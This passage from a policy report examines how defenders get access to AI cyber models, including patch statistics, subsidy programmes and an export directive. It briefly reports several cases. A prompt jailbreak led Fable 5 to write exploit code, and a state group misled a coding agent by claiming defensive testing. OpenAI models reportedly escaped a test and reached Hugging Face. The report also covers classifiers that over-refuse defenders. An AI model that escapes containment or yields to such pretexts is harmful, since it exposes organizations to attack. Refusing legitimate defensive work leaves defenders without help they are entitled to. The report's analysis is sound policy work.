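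| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Lack of time does not fully explain the gap. Many of these reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a reporter makes a flaw public. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

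Some of these reports did not describe flaws that needed a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so some were probably wrong. The total of 629 patched flaws may also leave out patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and it doesn't show how many of the patched flaws were serious. In May, when Anthropic counted serious flaws separately, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them.

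VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, uses a much lower figure of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure." Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found that VulnCheck had counted only the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks individual findings. The total of 629 also includes other patches that maintainers have released.

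VulnCheck also points out that duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is evidence of messy records and perhaps of wasted work for maintainers, who had received many of the duplicate reports. It does not support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding the flaws first.

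VulnCheck found only two cases of attackers exploiting any of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a reason to doubt how dangerous the flaws were. That may be right, but the count would also be low if maintainers had patched dangerous flaws before anyone exploited them, which is the purpose of arming software makers first.

### Whether the makers can write the fixes

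A company with paid engineers can usually patch its own code once it knows where the flaw is. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for its business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this went quickly largely because they were fixing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

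How much work vulnerability reports create depends heavily on their quality. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a very different result for an early version of Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Outside testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid.

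Both results may be accurate. Curl is one project, and Stenberg was judging whether each report described a vulnerability in curl as people use it, which can be a stricter test than whether a bug exists. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who considered Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer can confirm them right away.

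Anthropic offers the scanning service to maintainers who agree to receive findings that no person has checked. This removes the bottleneck of Anthropic's own review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. But maintainers must then check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so the service does little for those furthest behind.

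Other efforts provide money or engineers. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers deal with the reports. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called such commitments "a genuine start." The Linux Foundation has also launched Akrites, an industry effort that offers fixes to maintainers and will take over the job itself for critical software that no one maintains. *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes a similar effort by a software company. Models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. If that works as well for volunteers as for companies, the number of unpatched flaws could fall quickly, but the November figures do not yet show this.

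### Whether users install them in time

A browser that updates itself may install a patch within days, but a patch to a code library inside other products takes more steps to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that helps billions of devices check that they are communicating with the right website or server. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but the maker of each affected device must add the new version to its own software, and then someone has to update the device. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers fix it, so its count doesn't measure whether organizations that struggle to patch have updated their devices.

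A patch can also make things worse for those who delay installing it, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what the maker changed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits. If so, users have less time to install each patch just as makers start to issue many more. Makers should still fix flaws, since attackers with their own models could find them anyway. But the benefit of each patch would depend more on how quickly users install it, and trailing-edge organizations are slow to do so.

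### Whether the head start lasts long enough

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. If it takes six, the normal 90 days for fixing a reported flaw would use up half of that time, not counting the time needed to check the flaw beforehand or install the patch afterward.

The time until open-weight models catch up matters more, because attackers can run them without a developer's safeguards. If AISI's recent estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. This extrapolation does not show that such a model exists, but it means the head start could already have been ending when Anthropic counted 629 patches.

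Supporters can answer that makers will get more than one head start. Anthropic has released several newer Mythos models since April, and if makers keep getting the best model first, they can keep finding flaws that attackers' models miss. But this does not help with the thousands of flaws that an older model has already found, because an attacker with a model as good as that older one can look for whichever of them remain unpatched.

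### The charge of favoring large firms

Glasswing's defenders argue that it mainly benefits organizations without access to the model, even though the list of launch partners made it easy to object that Glasswing "protects the protected." A small clinic has no use for a model that finds flaws in operating systems, because it cannot change the operating system. It needs Microsoft or Apple to fix the flaw and send an update. Giving the clinic access would also add another place from which attackers could steal the model.

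They can also point to changes since April. The June expansion added healthcare, power and water. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to reach organizations that will never qualify for direct access. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers receive results such as security alerts or suggested patches, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October the company started a program that pairs its models and engineers with security companies to protect critical infrastructure.

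This is a good answer to the claim that only large firms can benefit. It is weaker evidence that smaller organizations have benefited, because Anthropic has published no count of the partners' patches or of the customers that installed them. The $35 million is in Claude credits, which cannot pay a maintainer's salary. A security product helps only organizations that have one and can act on its alerts. Even with better code, many towns and small firms would still have old equipment that its makers no longer patch and networks that let in anyone with a stolen password.

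## The case for reaching the weakest defenders directly

Some security officials want AI developers and governments to help the weakest defenders directly, because helping software makers first does little about weaknesses that lie in one organization's network rather than in shared code. A web browser patch, for example, does not help a water utility whose pump controls accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the internet, or a town that has lost track of which computers it owns.

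### Mussington's parity argument

David Mussington led infrastructure security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to early 2024. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, he argued in the HSToday article *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that Project Glasswing "protects the protected."

Mussington's argument starts with what attackers can already do. Researchers ran a mid-tier open-weight model on the code of Google's Chrome browser, using a harness (software that directs the model's work and turns its answers into actions). It found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and Google confirmed all ten. Mussington concluded that restricting Mythos Preview would not keep most of its abilities from attackers. His priority is therefore to get defenders equally good tools in time, which he calls defensive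 parity.

Glasswing's launch partners were the organizations that least needed help to reach parity. They included no rural electric cooperatives, regional hospitals or small-town water utilities, and none of the federal agencies responsible for those sectors. Each of the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure has such an agency. The Environmental Protection Agency covers water, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services covers hospitals. Small operators already deal with these agencies, so Mussington proposed extending Glasswing to the operators through them. He thought the National Cyber Director, the White House's lead official on cybersecurity, could arrange this without completely redesigning the program.

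Mussington also argued that giving the best tools only to the best-defended organizations widens the gap between them and everyone else. It does, but a wider gap does not by itself harm a rural hospital, which also benefits from patches to shared software. The hospital is worse off if attackers gain more from AI than it does, which is likely where its weaknesses are in its own setup rather than in shared software.

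Misconfiguration, meaning insecure setup, matters a lot in attacks on infrastructure. The differential access framework lists five cases and attributes all of them wholly or mostly to misconfiguration. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, through a remote connection that did not require two-factor login. That connection would have let them in even if software makers had fixed every flaw in the company's software. Five chosen examples cannot show how common this is, however.

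Mussington thought industrial control systems were the one area where defenders still had time. In the tests he cited, frontier models completed an average of 1.3 of the seven steps in realistic attacks on these systems, partly because their training data contains little about the protocols the systems use. He suggested that the government begin actively deploying defenses once models reach four steps. The 1.3 average predates the two Astra models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so it is probably out of date. He also noted that no realistic public test range existed for tracking this ability, and a threshold is of little use without one.

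### The complaints of May 2026

In May, senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join projects that test the cyber capabilities of new models, Axios reported. In the NASCIO and Deloitte survey, 47% of state security chiefs had said they weren't confident they could fend off AI-enabled attacks. "We are under-resourced," Alan Fuller, Utah's chief information officer, told Jenkins (2026). He worried that his state's AI monitoring would not be enough if hackers had frontier models within six to nine months, as some experts expected.

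Anthropic briefed more than 100 public-sector technology officials. In June it invited states and other government agencies to join a defense program limited to 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). Although the headline refers to Mythos, Anthropic had said the program would use its generally available models. A limit of 100 leaves room for about two agencies per state and very few towns.

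Companies that supply operational technology complained too. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* cites four anonymous people who described frustration at private meetings. One said the people who chose the first Glasswing partners "weren't thinking in those terms." Iran-backed hackers had recently disrupted control systems in several American sectors, targeting equipment made by Rockwell Automation.

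The equipment firms' complaint is hard to dismiss even for someone who favors arming software makers first, because these firms make software. A flaw in a widely used pump controller affects every utility that runs it, and usually only the manufacturer can write the patch. Some of the pressure seems to have eased by June, when Anthropic added power and water operators to Glasswing. The industrial security company Dragos also had access by then. But a defender that relies on a developer's model can lose it through no fault of its own. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Dragos kept its access when a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

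### Low-maturity critical actors

The differential access framework has a category for the organizations Mussington had in mind. Low-maturity critical actors provide services that many people depend on, but they lack the ability to adopt AI security tools themselves. The main examples are companies that run power grids, pipelines and refineries. Several things stand in their way:

- Adding AI tools to old control equipment may require rebuilding large parts of the system.
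- Operators often isolate control systems from other networks for security. Connecting them to an AI model could undo some of that protection.
- Large American electricity companies must meet security standards that require extensive documentation, which slows any change.
- Few operators employ anyone who knows how to set up and manage AI tools.

All of these obstacles would remain even if the model were free. The framework therefore advises AI developers to work with the companies that already serve these operators, including equipment manufacturers, the contractors who install control systems, and managed security providers, which monitor their customers' networks around the clock. A provider can learn to use a model once and then apply it for dozens of utilities. Vetting one provider is also easier than vetting dozens of utilities, any of which might let the model leak.

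AI tools could start with simple jobs: keeping an up-to-date list of the devices on an industrial network, finding connections to the office network that should not exist, and learning normal traffic patterns to flag anything unusual. This would catch many misconfigurations without anyone having to patch equipment such as turbines. In the longer term, manufacturers would use the models to build safer equipment.

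Mussington would probably accept much of this, since he also described operators with no team able to run frontier AI tools. He differs on who should be the intermediary between the model and the operator. A commercial provider has engineers, but it serves paying customers, and a rural utility may not be one of them. A federal agency can choose whom to help based on need, if it still has the staff.

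### Three ways to deliver the help

AI developers have since tried three ways of getting help to these organizations.

| | Direct subsidy | Shared intermediary | Security products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), September 2026 | Anthropic's access changes, August 2026 |
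| Who qualifies | Defenders with limited resources; priority for water, power, state and local government, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers | An initial group of governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes | Customers of partner companies; businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plans |
| What they get | Subsidized use of OpenAI's cyber models, training and technical support | Use of the models with guided training and hands-on help | A specific result, such as an alert or a suggested patch |
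| Who does the repairs | The organization's own staff, with some help | The organization's own staff, with help coordinating the work | The customer or its security provider |
| Known uptake | 2,000 organizations and workspaces approved for Daybreak before the subsidy began | CIS announced no number of participants | Work with partners still early in August |

OpenAI has committed $1 billion to the subsidy and wants participants to use it within six months, by early March 2027. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the models can review old code, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. Participants get subsidized use of OpenAI's products along with training and support, and OpenAI has not said how it will divide the total. Split evenly among 10,000 organizations, it would come to $100,000 each, which might pay a security specialist for a year,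 but participants cannot spend it that way. OpenAI's list of priorities leaves out hospitals, although the announcement mentions health systems elsewhere.

The 2,000 organizations and workspaces already using Daybreak include security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement, so we can learn little about small towns from that number. OpenAI's response to the recent attacks on American water systems is better evidence. It offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It reported that teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked, without interrupting water service. It did not report how many utilities took part or how small they were.

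An earlier program shows how slowly this kind of help can spread. In June 2024 the White House announced that technology companies would offer free and low-cost security help to rural hospitals. By September, about 350 of some 1,800 small and rural hospitals were using it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals* (2024). Microsoft's part of the program had more than 550 participants by March 2025, according to company figures reported in CyberExperts' *Rural Hospitals Strengthen Defenses with Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Lifeline*. It took nine months to reach nearly a third of rural hospitals, while OpenAI hopes to use up its subsidy in six months. Hospitals with fewer staff probably took longer to sign up.

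An intermediary that defenders already know may do better. MS-ISAC provides warnings and incident support to thousands of public organizations, and a town clerk may be more willing to take its advice than an AI company's. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026), which runs MS-ISAC, chose organizations with different levels of security for the pilot and plans to publish guidance for others. The pilot is therefore a good way to learn what works, but it will take time to help anyone outside the first group. MS-ISAC's reach has also shrunk. It lost more than 10,000 local members after its federal funding ended, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*.

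Anthropic's approach requires less of the people it is supposed to help, because customers receive patches or alerts without using the model directly. Since August, businesses on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. They pay the usual price for the usage, and Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch.

Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, so it is most useful to organizations that write software. A rural hospital writes little or no software and cannot scan the records system it rents from a vendor. The hospital would gain more from the security products that Anthropic's partners are building with Mythos 5, because a company that already watches its network could start sending better warnings. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services of this kind. Such products could reach many organizations,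 but they would miss the many small ones that have no outside security provider.

A subsidy is most useful to a mid-sized utility with a few technical staff and no money for AI tools. An organization with no technical staff is more likely to benefit from a good security provider than from access to a powerful model.

### Executive Order 14409 and CISA

In June, President Trump gave CISA a formal role in this work. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the agency 30 days from June 2 to release directives and other guidance that would "facilitate access" to security tools for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" (Section 2(c)(iii)). The tools can include "covered frontier models," which the director of the National Security Agency has designated for their advanced cyber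 capabilities.

This duty is modest. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, and guidance comes with no funding. The order makes covered models available only "where appropriate" and depends on funding from Congress. It also states that nobody can enforce it in court, so a rural hospital that receives no help has no claim against the government.

CISA was also in poor shape for a new task, and it could not yet give a rural utility much help while it was still working out how to use a model on its own network. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the agency did not have access to Mythos Preview and had lost more than a third of its workforce. Soon after the order, its acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted that the agency was ready. He promised federal agencies access to AI platforms within days and binding directives shortly afterward, Cybersecurity Dive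 reported. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that several officials elsewhere in the government were also frustrated by the lack of direction.

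Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot program launched at the end of August, connects water utilities in Texas with security and AI companies. The companies test the utilities' defenses and help strengthen them for free. CISA and EPA are federal partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026), but the National Cyber Director's office and Texas Cyber Command oversee the work. At the launch, Governor Greg Abbott cited an Iranian-backed attack on 30 water systems in 12 states, as CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reported.

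The National Cyber Director's office and HHS launched a similar pilot for rural hospitals, Project Lifeline 250, on October 26 (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). It offers free cybersecurity help to hospitals in South Carolina (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*). This is fairly close to what Mussington proposed, since HHS runs the hospital pilot and EPA is a partner in the water pilot, but each pilot covers only one state. Neither covers community banks, which can apply for OpenAI's subsidy.

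CISA's own plans will take longer. The strategy it published in October allows a year for reviewing its services while it rebuilds after the staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A review makes sense for an agency that has lost so many people, but by Anthropic's June estimate, the head start could end before the review is finished.

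In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill that would have CISA buy AI tools for infrastructure operators and help them find and fix flaws, with priority for nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) contrasts the bill with Watershed 250, which critics fault for relying on volunteers with no significant budget. The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, or about $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. OpenAI's subsidy is ten times as large and lasts six months, but it pays only for what OpenAI chooses to offer.

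### Credits do not supply staff

Critics of these programs say the weakest defenders need people more than tools. Axios reported that state and local governments probably could not fix everything that Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber found, even if they had access, because they lack the staff and money. For that reason, some were in no hurry to get the models. Chris Grove of Nozomi Networks told Axios that adding AI to bad security leaves an organization with many security problems to solve.

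The problem is worse for old industrial equipment, because operators usually cannot take it offline easily and often depend on the vendor for patches. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security company Halcyon, told Nextgov/FCW that companies need to think about where to start once they have access. A utility with one technician and 300 findings needs someone to say which five to fix this month, or the list may only add to the technician's work.

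When the White House announced its program for rural hospitals in 2024, experts were already complaining that it did not address the need to hire people to monitor the systems, according to a reporter interviewed on New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Many local governments still have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

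Supporters of direct help mostly accept the point and answer that access should come with people to help use it. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations published an open letter on cyber defense, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* contains the letter, in which the signers ask governments to fund security first for essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. They want hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get AI along with hands-on support through trusted security providers. For systems that cannot be patched without disrupting a service, they recommend other protections, which could mean blocking outside connections to an old controller.

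Many of the signers sell the products and services they recommend, but the letter also sets a standard for judging them. It asks security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their programs, they mostly gave other figures, such as dollars committed, organizations approved and products launched.

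Supporters can also reply that AI reduces the number of people an organization needs. Models can rank findings by urgency and draft the fixes, leaving a person to check them. If a problem that took a specialist two working days now takes two hours, that specialist can handle eight times as many. This is a strong argument for giving models to security providers, which employ specialists, but a much weaker one for giving them to a town that has no specialist to check the work.

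Such a town could share a specialist with others. In testimony to a House science subcommittee, Nicole Tisdale recommended that Congress fund a "circuit rider" program for rural water systems, in which experts would travel from one small utility to the next. A visiting expert could use the AI credits that the utility cannot use alone, and would notice the control panel that anyone can reach from the internet. The expert's salary would need separate funding.

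## The case for wide release and the case for holding back

Patches, subsidies and visiting experts take months to reach the organizations that need them most, so it matters when strong models become widely available. Some people want these models released widely and soon, because they expect determined attackers to get comparable tools whatever a developer decides. Others want developers to wait, so that slow organizations can repair their systems before such tools become cheap and common.

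### Defenders turned away by safeguards

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how safeguards can hinder defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped an internal test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Five senators wrote in an August letter (US Senate, 2026) that Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too much of the work. An attacker who meets a refusal can switch models just as easily, and has no employer or regulator to object.

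Safeguards block defenders because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A technician who wants to know whether a flaw in the hospital's own server is dangerous types roughly what an intruder would. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. The company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

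In OpenAI's own test, reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only trusted defenders can use, completed 95%. OpenAI presumably wants a low rate for the general public. But users approved for Daybreak Blue, one of its levels of verified access, had only 2% of these requests completed, so their approval made almost no difference to this kind of work.

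An organization with no security staff would rarely make such requests itself. It is more likely to suffer when a small security provider it depends on cannot get approval or doesn't know to apply.

### The open-weights letter

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the broadest case for wide release. It appeared on July 24, amid talk of a US ban on Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

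The letter argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Any team with the hardware can run an open-weight model, and more teams will find and fix more flaws. Closed models carry risks too, because people can steal or misuse them, and relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. An organization that runs a model on its own computers can keep using it if the provider withdraws service.

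The signers acknowledge that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They give no evidence that defenders would gain more than attackers. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or AI products that would benefit from wider use of open-weight models.

David Mussington's view that open-weight models with a good harness can already do much of an attacker's work also supports wide release. But his evidence in HSToday shows that the model matters too. In one test on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for the previous generation.

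Export controls on encryption offer a precedent for wide release. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption like a weapon, but knowledge of how to build it spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software. By 2000, the government had dropped most of the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski, who teach at the University of Surrey, see the same problem with open-weight models, which are also easy to copy. The comparison is weaker when it comes to harm, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that can attack can be used against others.

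A closed model does not stop every determined attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations and succeeded against a few. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have been monitoring how the model was used.

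Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Willison reports that it published a reply three days later, in which it warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later the company received an export control directive from the US government.

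Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to a foreign person. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

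The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Getting around a model's safeguards this way is called jailbreaking. Hellard writes in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also raised broader concerns about frontier models with officials.

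Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it exposed unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said it had seen only minor, already known flaws. When it repeated the work with less capable models, several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check these specific claims. The directive gave no details of the government's concern.

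While the models were offline, more than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort. The signers described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. They said the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, a routine job for defenders that other models could also do. They also warned that withdrawing the models could be "dangerous" with China's open-source models only months behind, according to Virginia Business.

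The experts were probably right about this jailbreak. A defender who had started using Fable 5 lost it that evening, while an attacker could find the same flaws with a weaker model. But their letter supports a narrower conclusion than the open-weights letter does. They pointed to the strong protections Anthropic had built into Fable 5, so they were defending releasing a model with safeguards.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Commerce Department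 kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement put some of the burden on defenders.

The company has since proposed a common way to score jailbreaks by how much more they let someone do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same thing. A score like this would have given the government a reason to wait before cutting off a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

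### Access by nationality

The June directive restricted access by citizenship, which is a poor guide to whether someone is defending a network or attacking one. A French engineer protecting an American hospital lost the right to use Fable 5, as did a hospital in France. When the government relaxed the directive on June 26, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but otherwise released Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

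Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea of a trailing-edge organization to whole countries. A country's defenders can fall behind because they cannot afford the best models, or because another government has cut off their access. Better management at a hospital or a water company would not solve this. Few countries can build a replacement, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

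Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbors, and keep open-weight models as a backup. But the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, and China could restrict future ones. The two also want continued spending on basic security, because basic failings still account for most break-ins. For now, an unpatched server is probably a bigger problem for a small foreign hospital than losing access to a frontier model.

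Companies apply their own restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

The claim that OpenAI dropped security researchers outside the United States and Europe from Daybreak has less support. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a verified user reported losing Daybreak Blue on August 19, around the same time as several others. Another user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that OpenAI had blamed a technical fault and asked for a new application, which then came back as ineligible. These complaints suggest a faulty verification system and do not establish a rule about countries, though the effect on a defender who loses access is the same either way.

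Unpredictable access also worries the five U.S. senators, who argued that customers may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict whether a model will stay available. They asked the administration to publish its criteria for restricting a model and to give companies a way to appeal. They noted that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 in June after discussions with the administration.

### What a delay can buy

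One argument for holding back is that defenders need time to fix the flaws a model finds. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2, it wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Each month before attackers have an equally good model gives maintainers time to write patches and slow organizations time to install them, and those patches keep working after attackers catch up.

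Delaying a release can help even if it doesn't stop the most determined attackers. A state's hackers can build a harness around an open-weight model and run it for weeks. A criminal looking for easy money may wait for a product that automates most of the attack, and small firms have more to fear from that criminal than from a foreign intelligence service. Keeping the easiest tools off the market for six months would protect these firms from many attackers.

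Releasing a model too early can also be harder to correct than releasing it too late. Anthropic could add a classifier for every Fable 5 user after the Amazon report, but Moonshot AI cannot do this for copies of its models that people have already downloaded. A developer that has waited too long can still release the model the next day, although defenders will have lost some time. This argument is strong against releasing the weights of a dangerous model, but much weaker against offering a closed model with safeguards.

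Developers also need time to build safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. The safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with what it considered its strongest safeguards yet, having doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. In October, Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 launched only two months after Mythos Preview was announced, so he was probably counting from an earlier date.

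The heads of both leading American developers have since argued for more time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that developers might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) similarly argued for giving risk prevention time to keep up. OpenAI also signed the open-weights letter, which is consistent with Altman's position because a company can want slower progress at the frontier and still oppose limits on open models.

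### The November release pause

In an essay on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

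The release pause is separate from the six-week training delay, although Johnson's article treats it as part of that delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic is delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks and that no specific incident prompted this. The release pause keeps finished models from the public until the classifiers improve, with no fixed end date.

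Pausing general release gives defenders a head start only if some of them can use the new models in the meantime. Anthropic could offer a new model to vetted partners first, as it did with Mythos Preview. If it gives the model to nobody outside the company, defenders get no new tool, though they get more time to fix the flaws already found with older models. Competitors also keep working during the pause. Amodei hopes they will follow Anthropic's example, but one company's pause cannot delay attackers for long if the others release comparable models.

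The pause may cost Anthropic less than it seems to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, although Amodei described such delays as costly.

### How long a head start lasts

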